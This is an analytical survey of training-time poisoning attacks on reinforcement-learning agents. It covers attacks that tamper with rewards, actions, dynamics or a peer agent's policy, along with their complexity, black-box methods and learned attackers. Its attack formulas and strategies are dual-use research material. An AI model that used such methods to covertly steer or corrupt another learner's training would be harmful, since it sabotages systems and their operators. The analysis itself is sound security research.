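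An attacker that changes the dynamics also changes how much time the victim spends in each state. The conditions now multiply unknown transition probabilities by unknown shares of time, so they are no longer linear, and a search can get stuck on a solution that no small adjustment improves. Some targets are also impossible to achieve. If every state gives the same reward, no change to the dynamics can make the victim prefer one destination to another.

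Rakhsha and colleagues made the problem easier by leaving the target actions alone and changing only where the other actions lead, for example by sending the victim to the state with the lowest value. The value of every state under the target policy then stays fixed, and the conditions become linear again. This works if the change reduces the victim's future reward enough. An action with an immediate reward of 10 stays attractive if the worst state it can lead to reduces the victim's later reward by only 5.

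They timed these calculations on a chain of four states and on a longer one of 100:

| What the attacker changes | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.01 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Dynamics | 3.3 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Dynamics of non-target actions only | 0.03 seconds | 1.2 seconds |

The middle row gives results for an approximate method because no efficient exact method was available. Restricting the attacker's options made its search about 100 times faster, which fits Xu's claim about the action space, but the resulting attack changed the environment more. An attacker that sets rewards also has a large action space, yet its search was the fastest on the longer chain, so search time depends on the structure of the problem as well as the number of options.

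### When rewards have a floor and a ceiling

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that must stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't push them below 0. (This is a different Xu from the author of the thesis.) The paper's counterexample has two states, here called rooms, and episodes of two steps. The victim can stay in its room or switch to the other.

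| | Reward for staying | Reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Room 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the victim always to stay, and it interferes only when the victim disobeys. A victim that starts in room 1 and obeys earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the victim instead switches first and then stays in room 2, the attacker can lower the reward for the switch only to 0. The victim still earns 0.6 on the second step, which is more than it earns by obeying.

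Replacing actions doesn't work either. The victim earns 1.6 if the attacker lets the switch go ahead. If the attacker makes it stay instead, it earns 0.5, the same as it would have earned by obeying, so the attacker can at best make obeying and disobeying pay equally.

An attacker with both powers succeeds by making the victim stay when it tries to switch and reporting a reward of 0. The victim then earns 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is less than 0.5. The same method works in any environment where the target actions earn some reward on average, because disobeying takes the victim to the same place as obeying would have, but without the reward for that step. The attacker doesn't need to know the dynamics, the rewards or the victim's algorithm.

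The number of interventions this attack needs depends on how well the victim learns. Under attack, the target policy is the victim's best option, so every disobedient step adds to its regret. A good learner's regret over T episodes grows roughly as √T. Dividing this regret by the smallest average reward of any target action gives an upper limit on the number of disobedient steps, and the attacker intervenes only on those steps. Logarithmic factors aside, the number of interventions therefore grows as √T, multiplied by a power of the episode length H that depends on the victim's algorithm. A hundred times as many episodes require only ten times as many interventions. Rangi and colleagues also point to a robust learner that withstands any attack using far fewer than √T interventions, so no attack can succeed against every learner with that few.

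The word "infeasible" in the paper's comparison table overstates the difficulty of single-handle attacks. An attacker willing to alter rewards even when the victim takes the target action could report a reward of 1 for every target action and 0 for everything else. This makes any target policy the best one without breaking the limits. But the victim soon takes the target action on most steps, so the attacker has to keep altering most of its rewards, and the total tampering grows in proportion to T. With the second handle, the attacker can succeed with much less tampering.

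Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, found the same trade-off for an attacker that can only replace actions. Such an attacker can swap the best action with the target action. In the river example, the robot would cross the bridge when it commands "wait", and wait when it commands "bridge". It then learns to command "wait", although waiting is its worst move. But the attacker has to keep swapping forever, and the robot loses nothing because it still crosses the bridge every time. Liu and Lai's other attack replaces fewer actions because it leaves target actions alone, so it needs every state to offer some action that is worse than the target.

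### Acting only through another agent

An attacker without access to the victim's rewards, actions or surroundings may still control another agent that the victim interacts with. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) call this agent the victim's peer. The attacker fixes the peer's policy, and the victim learns the best response to it.

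In their simplest example, both agents move once. The peer plays a or b, and the victim plays a, b or "no-op" (doing nothing). The victim earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and r for no-op, with r between 0 and 1. The peer normally plays a, so the victim does too. The attacker wants to make no-op the victim's best choice by a margin of ε.

If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim earns p on average by playing a and 1 − p by playing b. The larger of these is at least 0.5, and equals 0.5 only if the peer plays both moves equally often. No-op's reward, r, must exceed this larger value by at least ε, so the attack is feasible only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. The peer has to randomise, because the victim can match a predictable peer and earn 1. With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, any p between 0.4 and 0.6 works, and p = 0.6 departs least from the peer's usual behaviour. An attacker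 with access to the rewards could instead raise r to 1 + ε.

With more than one step, the peer's policy affects both which states the victim reaches and what reward it gets there. Suppose the peer leads a disobedient victim to some state with probability p and gives it a reward of 1 there with probability q. The average reward for disobeying is then pq. If the attacker needs to keep this at or below 0.1, it can choose p = 1 and q = 0.1, or p = 0.1 and q = 1. Halfway between these two policies, p and q are both 0.55, and the average reward is about 0.3, which is above the limit. Products like pq make the conditions quadratic, so an attacker can't rely on blending policies to find one that works.

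Mohammadi and colleagues proved that even deciding whether a working policy exists is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into an attack problem. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause has three terms, and at least one of them must hold. An example with two clauses is "x or y or z" and "not-x or not-y or z". The corresponding environment works like this:

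- Chance picks a clause, and the peer picks one of its three terms. The victim moves to the state for that term.
- In the state for x, the target action leads to a state where the peer decides what x is worth. The alternative pays the victim the equivalent of 1 and ends the episode.
- In the state for not-x, the target action ends the episode with nothing. The alternative leads to the state where the peer decides what x is worth.
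- The peer can make x worth more than 1, which stands for "true", or less than 0, which stands for "false".

The victim obeys at x only if x is worth more than 1, and at not-x only if x is worth less than 0. A peer that sometimes sends the victim to x can therefore never send it to not-x. In the example, if the peer picks x from the first clause, it can pick not-y from the second but cannot pick not-x. A peer policy that forces the target must pick a term from every clause without contradicting itself, so its choices solve the puzzle. Conversely, any solution to the puzzle yields such a policy. A fast test for whether attacks exist would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT, and no such method is known.

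Practising on a simulated victim doesn't avoid the NP-hardness, because the result also applies to programs that learn by trial and error. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would meet a hard environment. The proof uses environments built only to encode puzzles. If the peer can't influence where the victim goes, and the victim visits every state, the quadratic terms disappear and the problem becomes easy.

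Mohammadi and colleagues could often find attacks in small environments despite the quadratic terms. Their method holds the victim's visiting frequencies fixed, solves the simpler problem that remains, changes the peer's policy slightly and repeats. On a laptop, 200 rounds took about eight seconds for a task with nine states and about a minute and a half for one with ten. Whether the method found an attack depended on how the researchers tuned it, and a failed search doesn't prove that no attack exists.

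This result goes against a simple reading of Xu's second factor. In the nine-state task, the peer has two moves per state, so the attacker sets only nine probabilities. An attacker who could change the rewards would have at least 18 numbers to set but would face a much easier problem.

### A victim that has stopped learning

Attacks on a trained victim are easier to plan. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that when the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. Their attacker can alter the environment's state and the victim's observations, actions and rewards. The MDP's state begins each step as the environment's state, then grows to include the victim's observation, its action and finally its reward. The attacker chooses an alteration at each of these four points. It can aim to reduce the victim's reward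 or to make the victim follow a target policy as often as possible.

The attacker's MDP is not much larger than the victim's. On a 10 by 10 grid with 100 possible observations, five actions and three possible rewards, it has 100 + 10,000 + 50,000 + 150,000 = 210,100 states, which a computer handles easily. If the rewards and the victim's policy are deterministic and the victim sees its true position, it has only 100 states, one for each cell of the grid. McMahan and colleagues concluded that an attacker can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time if rewards take finitely many values or the attacker doesn't change them. An attacker that doesn't know the environment or the victim's policy can learn an optimal attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

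In one of their tests, the victim crosses a 10 by 10 grid with lava in some cells, and the attacker can interfere only near two of the corners. The victim scores 3 without an attack, −160 under the best attack on its actions, and −100 under the best attack on its observations. Defending can be harder than attacking, because finding even a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations.

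Poisoning is different because the victim is still learning. McMahan and colleagues handle victims with limited memory by adding that memory to the attacker's state. The attacker's MDP then stays polynomial in the size of the victim's policy, written as a table that maps every possible history to an action. For a learning victim, this table would be enormous. Tracking the Q-table instead, as Brafman and Tennenholtz did, helps, but not enough. Even if the attacker records only whether each of the 64 entries for a 4 by 4 grid is high or low, there are 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations.

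Data are also harder to gather when the victim is learning, because the attacker would have to reset the victim before it could face the same policy again. With a fixed victim, the attacker can treat each episode as a fresh attempt.

### How many samples an ignorant attacker needs

An attacker that knows neither the environment nor the victim has to learn from samples. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* reports, in its overview of earlier work, that the best guarantee for a learner in an unknown MDP is a regret on the order of √(H²SAT), where S, A and H again stand for states, actions and episode length, and T is now the number of steps. This is also a lower bound, since for any learning algorithm there is some MDP on which it does no better. To bring its average loss per step down to δ, a learner therefore needs on the order of H²SA/δ² steps in the worst case. Doubling the number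 of states or actions doubles the steps needed, and doubling the episode length quadruples them.

An attacker that learns by trial and error is also a learner in an MDP, so the bound applies to it, with S and A counting the attacker's own states and actions. On a 4 by 4 terrain grid with three settings per cell, the terrain has 3¹⁶ possible shapes, and the victim has 4¹⁶ possible policies if it always makes the same move in a given cell. Each attacker state combines a terrain shape with a victim policy, so there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ states. The attacker also has 3¹⁶ actions, so SA is about 8 × 10²⁴. On a 5 by 5 grid, SA is about 8 × 10³⁸.

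These numbers support Xu's claim about the environment and the action space, but only for an attacker that treats every combination as unrelated to every other. Real terrain is smoother, which makes the search easier. The lower bound comes from MDPs designed to lack this smoothness. It shows that an attacker has to exploit some regularity, but not how many samples it needs once it does. The bound doesn't directly include Xu's third factor, the complexity of the target behaviour, although a more demanding target may require a longer attack.

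### Attacks that leave the learning to the victim

Some black-box attacks provably succeed without knowledge of the environment or the victim's algorithm. They avoid having to solve the attacker's enormous MDP because their strategy is fixed in advance: they make departing from the target behaviour less rewarding and wait for the victim to learn. The attacker only has to learn how strong the punishment must be, or which substitute action is bad enough. However, these attacks rely on the victim being a good learner that soon stops choosing actions that bring low reward.

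The combined attack of Rangi and colleagues needs no estimates. They also designed an attack for an attacker that can change only rewards, but by any amount. It estimates the average reward of each action and ignores the dynamics. When the victim disobeys, the attacker reports a reward so low that disobeying would be worse even if it led to the best possible future and obeying led to the worst. Suppose average rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ten steps remain after the current one. Obeying earns at least −11, and disobeying can earn up to 10 afterwards, so a reported reward just below −21 is enough. The attacker could use this figure from the start, and learning the actual rewards only lets it reduce the punishment. The total manipulation still grows as √T, and not knowing the environment adds only a factor of about √(log T). An attacker that can make large changes needs to know less about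 the environment, so a larger action space for the attacker makes this attack easier to find.

Liu and Lai's attacker can't exaggerate in this way, because it can only replace an action with another that the environment offers. If it knows the environment, it substitutes the worst available action whenever the victim doesn't take the target action. The expected number of replacements is then at most the victim's regret divided by the smallest gap in value, across all states, between the target action and the worst one. For a victim with the best possible regret, this limit grows in proportion to H and to the square roots of S, A and T. Halving the gap doubles the limit, so a small gap can matter more than any of these.

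Their black-box version, LCB-H, isn't given the worst action. It estimates the value of each action from the victim's experience, correcting for its own interference, and picks substitutes using cautious lower estimates. Liu and Lai proved that if a victim's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so does the number of actions the attack replaces. Against UCB-H, an efficient form of Q-learning, that number grows only logarithmically.

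*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents U2, an attack that changes the rewards of victims that learn the same task one after another. The attacker uses the first few victims to explore, giving them a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever they do. A good learner then has to keep trying every action, because it can't rule out that a neglected one gives slightly more reward than the rest. Meanwhile, the attacker records the true rewards and where each action leads. Once its estimates are accurate enough, it calculates a punishment that would work in every environment consistent with the data, and applies it to all later victims. An attacker that has already watched enough other learners can skip the exploration.

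The assumptions behind U2 are strong. Every policy must have some chance of reaching every state, which isn't true of an ordinary grid where moves always succeed and episodes start in one corner. The victims must also be accurate enough to detect differences that matter only in the state they visit least.

The bound on how many victims U2 needs for exploration grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. It grows in proportion to the number of states, S, and with up to the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which future rewards matter. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 can multiply the bound by 10,000. Another part of the bound grows with the fourth power of 1/μ, where μ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. Because the shares add up to 1, μ is at most 1/S. Where this part dominates and the victims are only just accurate enough,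 the bound grows at least as fast as S⁵, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by 32 or more. An upper bound may greatly overstate what the attacker needs, but this one suggests that rarely visited states are a source of difficulty, as the proofs about attack time did.

Rangi and colleagues object that U2 can't work on a single victim because it uses entire training runs for exploration. Their attack penalizes the victim from the beginning whenever it departs from the target behaviour, and can start again with each new victim.

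| Black-box attack | What it changes | What it assumes, besides a victim that learns well | How its cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangi and colleagues, combined | Actions, and rewards between 0 and 1 | Target actions earn some reward | As √T, times a power of H |
| Rangi and colleagues, rewards only | Rewards, by any amount | A known range for average rewards | As √T, times a higher power of H |
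| Liu and Lai, LCB-H | Actions | Every state offers an action worse than the target | More slowly than T; logarithmically against UCB-H |
| *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, U2 | Rewards, by any amount | Many victims in turn; every policy can reach every state | Exploration: steeply with S, 1/(1 − γ) and 1/μ, slowly with A |

In the first three rows, the numbers of states and actions also matter because they affect the victim's regret. A victim in a larger environment takes longer to stop deviating from the target behaviour.

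All four attacks need access to the victim's rewards or actions. None of them changes the environment's dynamics, which the attacker manipulates in Xu's experiments. In their comparison of earlier work, Rangi and colleagues list only a white-box attack on the dynamics, which requires knowledge of the environment and succeeds only under certain conditions.

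## Experiments with attackers that learn to tamper with rewards

An attacker with a fixed strategy avoids most of the search that Xu's claim is about. Zhang and colleagues studied that search in the same paper as their hand-designed Fast Adaptive Attack, by training a deep reinforcement learning algorithm called TD3 to attack simulated Q-learners. TD3 found faster attacks when it started from the hand-designed one, but when it started from scratch it failed to teach the complete target policy in all four tests.

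### Giving the attacker partial credit

As in the proofs, the attacker sees the whole Q-table and chooses how much to change the reward at each step. The proofs use a cost of 1 for every step on which any target state is still wrong. This cost gives a learning attacker very little guidance because it stays the same when only some of the target states are right.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on a smoother loss. For each target state, they calculate

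highest Q-value of a non-target action − highest Q-value of a target action + η

and count negative results as zero. The loss is the sum over all target states, and the small margin η rules out ties. Suppose the river robot values the bridge at −1 and the road at −2, and η is 0.1. The loss is then −1 + 2 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the attacker pushes the bridge's value down to −1.5, the loss falls to 0.6, although the robot still takes the bridge and the original cost is still 1. The attacker can therefore tell that it is making progress long before the robot's behaviour changes. It needs to read the Q-table to do so, which limits this method to white-box attackers.

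TD3 is designed for actions that are continuous numbers, and it improves its strategy in much the same way as the algorithm behind the terrain attack. It explores by adding random noise to its reward changes. Each training run lasted 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, or five million victim steps in total. The experiments compare four kinds of attack:

| Attack | What it responds to | Where the strategy comes from |
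|---|---|---|
| Learned non-adaptive | State, action and next state | TD3 |
| Learned from scratch | All of the above, the reward and the Q-table | TD3 |
| Hand-designed | The same | The Fast Adaptive Attack |
| Refined | The same | The Fast Adaptive Attack plus a correction learned by TD3 |

### Tighter limits and longer chains

On the five-state chain, with reward changes of up to Δ = 1, the refined attack forced the target policy in about 13 steps, compared with 30 for the hand-designed one. The victim's learning rate of 0.9 helps explain why the attack was so fast, and why adaptive attacks lost their advantage at Δ = 0.1. A reward change of 1 moves a Q-value by 0.9 in one update, which is enough to reverse most action rankings on this chain. A change of 0.1 moves it by only 0.09, less than the true gap of 0.14 between the two actions at the wall. A victim with a learning rate of 0.1,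 like the river robot, would be much harder to steer under the same limit on reward changes.

In tests on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with a generous limit of Δ = 2, the learned non-adaptive attacks slowed down roughly exponentially as the chain grew, while the hand-designed attack slowed down only linearly. The refined attack's cost also grew linearly.

These results measure how long the finished attack takes, whereas Xu's claim is about the effort of finding it. TD3 had the same amount of training on every chain, so the exponential growth may partly reflect a poorer search on the longer ones. The linear growth is weak evidence about the difficulty of searching, because both of those attacks started from a strategy that people had designed. Lengthening the chain also enlarges the environment and the target behaviour at the same time. The attacker's action is always a single number,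 so the experiments don't test the effect of giving the attacker more things to change.

### Why learning from scratch failed

The four tests of learning from scratch used a six-state chain, a 12-state chain and a 10 by 10 grid with two target policies. In each test, Zhang and colleagues counted how many target actions the victim had learned as the attack went on. An attack that was learned from scratch never got the victim to learn all the target actions, even on the six-state chain, where the researchers had tuned TD3's settings.

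They suspect that the attacker explored too little. When it targets only a few of many states, random changes to the rewards are unlikely to lead the victim to all of them. The attacker then learns to teach the target behaviour only in the target states that the victim visits often.

This problem can be severe on the six-state chain. Once the victim has settled on going right, it takes about 153,000 steps on average to wander to the wall, by the same calculation that gave 8,040 for five states. A training episode lasts only 1,000 steps. To bring the victim there sooner, the attacker has to reward "left" consistently in one state after another, a pattern that random noise rarely produces. The smoother loss may even discourage this detour. The target action is "right" everywhere except at the wall, so luring the victim left raises the loss before lowering it.

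Starting TD3 from the hand-designed attack solved the problem, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the hand-designed attack provides a complete working strategy as well as better exploration. A better test would train TD3 from scratch and change only how it explores.

### The order of the lessons

The two target policies on the grid show what TD3 can add to a good starting point. In both, the target states form a path, and a victim that takes the target action in one cell moves to the next. An attacker that leads the victim to the start of the path can therefore teach the target action in one cell after another without steering the victim to each.

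The hand-designed Fast Adaptive Attack begins at the farthest target state, which on this grid is the top left corner. The first target policy's path also begins there, and TD3 could hardly improve on the attack. The second target policy adds cells that come before the corner, so the attack starts in the middle of the path and then has to lead the victim back to the earlier cells. It took about 1,000 steps, while the version refined by TD3 took about 500. Teaching the farthest state first can therefore send the victim on a long route.

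This comparison nearly isolates the effect of the target behaviour's complexity on the difficulty of the attack, because the grid and the attacker's options stay the same. However, the second target policy is longer and also starts in a less convenient place for the hand-designed attack. Attackers learning from scratch failed with both policies, so the experiment can't show which policy is harder for an attacker to learn to teach. Two target policies on one grid are also a small sample.

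### Victims with neural networks

A Q-table for a 10 by 10 grid with four moves has 400 entries, which an attacker's network can take as input. A victim that uses a neural network may have many thousands of weights. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues attacked a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network. The victim's task was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. They froze all but the last layer of the victim's network so that the attacker had less to observe.

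The attacker had no target policy here and only tried to make a well-trained victim perform badly. Its attack worked much faster than deducting 1.1 from every reward, which turns the normal reward of 1 per step for balancing the pole into a loss of 0.1. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that it remained unknown how to scale many white-box reward attacks to tasks that require deep networks.

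Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, designed an attack for deep learners that avoids searching for a complete strategy. Their victims are policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of their actions directly. The attacker doesn't know the environment and can't experiment in it. It intercepts each batch of the victim's experience and can alter the rewards, states or actions before the victim learns from them. For each batch, it does the following:

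1. It updates a network called a critic, which estimates from the true data how much reward the victim can expect from each state.
2. It updates its imitation of the victim. A white-box attacker copies the victim's policy, while a black-box attacker trains a stand-in on the same data. The black-box attacker still has to know which learning algorithm the victim uses.
3. It uses the imitation to look for the small change to the batch that would most reduce the victim's reward after its next update, or bring it closest to a target policy.
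4. It estimates how much this change would alter the victim's next policy. Because it can poison only a limited number of batches, it saves its changes for those where the effect is large compared with earlier batches.

This attacker learns from the one victim it is attacking, so it never has to reset a victim and start again. But it plans only one update ahead, because the victim hasn't yet generated the later data, so it could miss attacks that succeed only after a detour, such as luring the victim on the chain to the wall.

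Sun and colleagues tested the attack on four learning algorithms and five simulated tasks, from CartPole to two-legged walking and running. It reduced the victims' rewards more than random tampering did. Random tampering sometimes improved the victim's performance. Choosing when to attack helped in almost all cases. The black-box version was effective, but less so than the white-box one.

The evidence on target policies is much narrower. Sun and colleagues show results for CartPole and LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. The target policy in both was to always go right, which is about as simple as a target policy can be. Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker without a target usually has the harder job, because it must first find out which behaviour is worst for the victim and then teach it. A less specific goal can also make the search harder in Zhang and Parkes's budget problem.

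The attack also takes a lot of computation. For complicated learning algorithms, the attacker estimates the effect of each reward by changing it slightly and simulating a whole update of the victim. Some of the victims learned from batches of 80 steps, so one round of adjustments to a batch's rewards requires about 80 simulated updates, and the attacker may need several rounds. It has to do this even for batches it leaves unchanged, to measure how vulnerable they are. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation and the uncertainty of the environment still make poisoning difficult in practice.

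### Later experiments

Few studies so far have examined attackers that start without knowing the dynamics. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists only five in its overview of earlier work, including those that introduced the black-box attacks LCB-H and U2.

In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, Li, Zhang and Wu (2024) had an attacker adjust both the rewards and the next states reported to a Q-learner. At the start, the attacker knew which next states were possible but not their probabilities. After each batch of data, it corrected its table of desired Q-values and the changes needed to produce them. In a small maze, the victim learned to go down instead of right at the crucial cell in all five repetitions. But each round included data for every action in every state, so the attacker never had to steer the victim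 to particular states. The experiment therefore does not test the exploration problem that Zhang and colleagues blamed for TD3's failure.

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* includes attackers that learn by trial and error to lower a victim's reward, without a target policy. In tasks with a single state and five actions, the attackers could tamper with 40 per cent of the rewards. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm for such tasks, had a regret of 8.7 without an attack, 34.2 under random tampering and 94.3 under an attacker trained against it. That attacker had to learn only five numbers, one for each action. A far more flexible attacker, which used a neural network to respond to the victim's history, raised the regret to 104.2, but this is not a clear improvement because the uncertainty is about 27 either way.

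Learning was less successful on a 5 by 5 grid. A Q-learner earned 225.6 without an attack and 224.7 under an attacker trained against Q-learners. An attacker trained against a different kind of victim reduced the reward to 198.1. The first attacker probably did worse because it had only five rounds of training, while the second had 300. Training against Q-learners requires many samples because they need many episodes to learn a stable policy, and the researchers gave them 100 before measuring their performance. Xu pointed to this need for many samples.

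The largest world in that paper is three-dimensional, and the victim sees it through small images. There, learned attacks reduced the reward of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, from 123.5 to about 84, while random tampering reduced it to 92.9. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so learning brought no clear advantage. This could mean that attacks are harder to learn in a more sophisticated environment, as Xu claims, but the attackers had trained only on victims other than PPO.

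Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested larger tasks with an attacker that calculates its reward changes instead of finding them by trial and error. In the three simulated control tasks, the target policies were for a running robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay out to the side instead of upright. Their method first represents the task by a set of features in which rewards and dynamics are linear. It then solves an optimisation problem to predict whether there is an attack that requires less and less interference as the victim learns.

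A neural network learns the features, and the result varies from one training run to the next. The same task therefore produced some versions that the method classed as vulnerable and others that it classed as resistant. The researchers collected 100 versions of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes:

| Task | Vulnerable versions in which the victim learned the target | Resistant versions in which it didn't |
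|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The difference between the two columns depended on whether the features allowed the attacker to make the target actions look better without changing the rewards for those actions. The task and the target behaviour were the same in both columns, so the size of the environment and the complexity of the target behaviour cannot explain the difference. These predictions apply to the learned versions of the tasks, and the researchers do not guarantee that they hold for the originals.

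## Experiments with attackers that learn to alter the victim's environment

In the tests of Zhang and colleagues, attackers that altered the victim's rewards and learned from scratch never taught the victim a complete target policy. Xu and colleagues had more success with an attacker that reshapes the terrain, even though it sets 16 numbers at each step instead of one. However, the target behaviour in their tests did the victim little harm. *Adaptive Discounting of Training Time Attacks* (Bector, Aradhya and colleagues, 2024) tested the same attack with a target that was much worse for the victim, and the attack stopped improving after about 11,000 training episodes.

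### Reshaping a small terrain

On the 4 by 4 terrain grid, the attacker adjusts the cell heights between periods of victim training, and is penalised both for changing the terrain and for the distance between the victim's policy and the target policy. Xu and colleagues prescribe actions only for the cells on the target path, whereas Rabinovich and colleagues had prescribed an action for every cell. In the other cells, the target policy copies whatever the victim is doing at the time, so the victim's choices there add no penalty and many different policies count as a success.

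They measured success as the share of target cells in which the victim picks the target action. By the end of the victim's training, the terrain attack had reached 95 per cent. An attacker that learned to change rewards reached 40 per cent, and one that combined learning with the hand-designed Fast Adaptive Attack reached 85 per cent. On a second, flat grid, the victim could finish at a goal worth 1 point or at another worth 2, and it preferred the first when left alone. The terrain attack redirected it to the second with a success rate of 94 per cent. (In the thesis, where a different algorithm trains the attacker, Xu gives the first result as nearly 100 per cent.)

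The comparison doesn't show that terrain strategies are easier to learn than reward strategies in general. The victims had a learning rate of 0.1, compared with 0.9 in the original reward experiments, and the lower rate makes them harder to steer with small reward changes. Xu and colleagues also don't state how large the reward changes could be.

The terrain attacker may also have had an easier exploration problem. On the chain, the attacker had to lure the victim to a wall at the opposite end from the victim's goal. Here the target path leads to the goal, so once the terrain favours that path, the victim visits all the target cells as it learns, and the attacker doesn't have to steer it to each one.

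A map in Xu's thesis shows the terrain after a finished attack. The target path now slopes down from start to goal, and the other routes have become rugged. The attack raised or lowered each of the 16 cells by one unit. Xu describes the changes as limited, which is true of their size but not of the number of cells changed.

### Practising on one learner and attacking another

Xu and colleagues expected a strategy practised on one proxy agent to work on other learners because the learning algorithm affects how quickly an agent finds the best path, but not which path is best. If the altered terrain makes the target path the best one, any competent learner should learn to follow it.

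They tested this with three algorithms that each keep a table of values. Q-learning and Sarsa update the table after every step, while Monte Carlo learning waits until the end of an episode. The researchers trained one attacker on each kind of proxy and tested each attacker against all three kinds of victim. Every combination reached more than 80 per cent success within 3,000 of the victim's steps.

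The attacker that had practised on the Monte Carlo proxy did worst. Xu and colleagues suggest that this proxy explored too little, and recommend practising on one that explores more. But they report the same 10 per cent chance of a random move for all three algorithms. Another possible reason is that a Monte Carlo learner updates its table less often, so the attacker sees less response to each of its changes.

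In a harder version of the test, the attacker couldn't read the victim's policy and had to infer it from the victim's moves. A neural network called an encoder compressed a stretch of moves into five numbers, which replaced the policy in the attacker's input. The attack ended up as successful as before but took longer, partly because the attacker had to collect enough moves first.

Xu's thesis extends the idea to 15 victims that learn the same task in separate copies of the environment. The attacker practised on three proxies, one for each learning algorithm. Its training objective penalised uneven progress, because a victim that behaved very differently from the rest might attract attention. The attack poisoned the whole group within three rounds of changes. An attacker trained on a single Q-learning proxy was about as fast, so the mix of proxies mainly made the victims change at a similar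 pace.

In all these tests, the proxy and the victim perform the same task in the same terrain. An attacker therefore needs an accurate copy of the victim's environment to practise in, even if it knows nothing about the victim. Xu acknowledges that a strategy works only for the task it was trained on, and suggests future work on attacks that could handle a different start or destination.

### When the attacker can't calculate its own cost

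To calculate the cost of an attack, the attacker needs the probabilities of each move's possible outcomes before and after its changes. It can work these out from the heights in a small grid, but not in most realistic environments. *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) replaces this cost with one that the attacker can estimate from observation. Its attacker doesn't know the victim's algorithm, the victim's policy or the environment's dynamics.

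The attacker observes trajectories, which are sequences of the victim's states and actions. An encoder turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, z. Two other networks, called decoders, test whether z contains the right information by making predictions from it. One predicts the victim's action from z and a state. The other predicts the next state from z, the current state and the action. The encoder reads one trajectory while the decoders make predictions about a different one from the same period, so the encoder has to capture how the victim and the environment generally behave instead of memorising a particular run.

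The attacker also encodes examples of the behaviour it wants, which gives z*. The cost of each round is then

(1 − ω) × (1 − similarity of z and z*) + ω × (size of the change to the environment / largest allowed change)

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The weight ω sets how much keeping changes small counts in the attacker's objective. The second term is needed because trajectories reflect only changes that affect the victim. If the attacker raises a hill in a corner that the victim never visits, z stays the same.

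On a 6 by 6 grid, the new attack did about as well as the 2021 version, which had access to the environment's dynamics. Training without that access took 83,066 seconds (about 23 hours), only about 20 per cent longer than the 69,537 seconds for the older attack. Once trained, either attack took about 30 seconds to carry out, so learning the new strategy took more than 2,700 times as long as using it.

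The 20 per cent doesn't include every way the missing knowledge could hinder a real attacker. This attacker still practised in the actual grid and could restart it after each attempt. It also needed examples of the target behaviour in the unaltered environment, which the researchers could write by hand for the grid.

### The price of small changes

Xu and colleagues also varied ω while keeping the grid, the attacker's options and the target path fixed. They measured how far the terrain differed from its natural shape once the victim had learned the whole target path.

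| Weight on small changes (ω) | Change to the terrain | Attacker's training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% ± 4.4 | Not reported |
| 0.1 | 44.7% ± 4.5 | About 300 |
| 0.2 | 44.0% ± 4.7 | Not reported |
| 0.3 | 41.2% ± 3.2 | Not reported |
| 0.4 | 41.1% ± 2.7 | Not reported |
| 0.5 | 40.2% ± 5.0 | About 800 |

The percentages seem to measure how large the attacker's change was relative to some maximum, because each one equals the total size of the change divided by 40. Xu and colleagues describe them instead as the share of settings that the attacker altered.

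Raising ω from 0.1 to 0.5 made training take more than two and a half times as long and reduced the change by about a tenth, though this reduction is uncertain because the ranges for the two settings overlap. Most of the benefit came from giving small changes any weight at all.

The formula suggests why a high weight slows learning. Suppose the similarity between the victim's natural behaviour and the target is 0.7. If the attacker does nothing, its cost is 0.3 × (1 − ω). If it succeeds with a 40 per cent change, its cost is 0.4 × ω. At ω = 0.1 these costs are 0.27 and 0.04, so the attacker does much better by succeeding. At ω = 0.5 they are 0.15 and 0.2, so in any single round it does better by leaving the terrain alone. It then has to learn that accepting a higher cost now can reduce its cost later.

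This is the most controlled comparison in the two papers, but it varies a factor that Xu's claim leaves out. Even with the same environment, options and target behaviour, an attacker can have a harder learning problem because it is also trained to be inconspicuous. The evidence is thin, though, since the researchers give training times for only two of the six weights, as an example.

### From hills to wind

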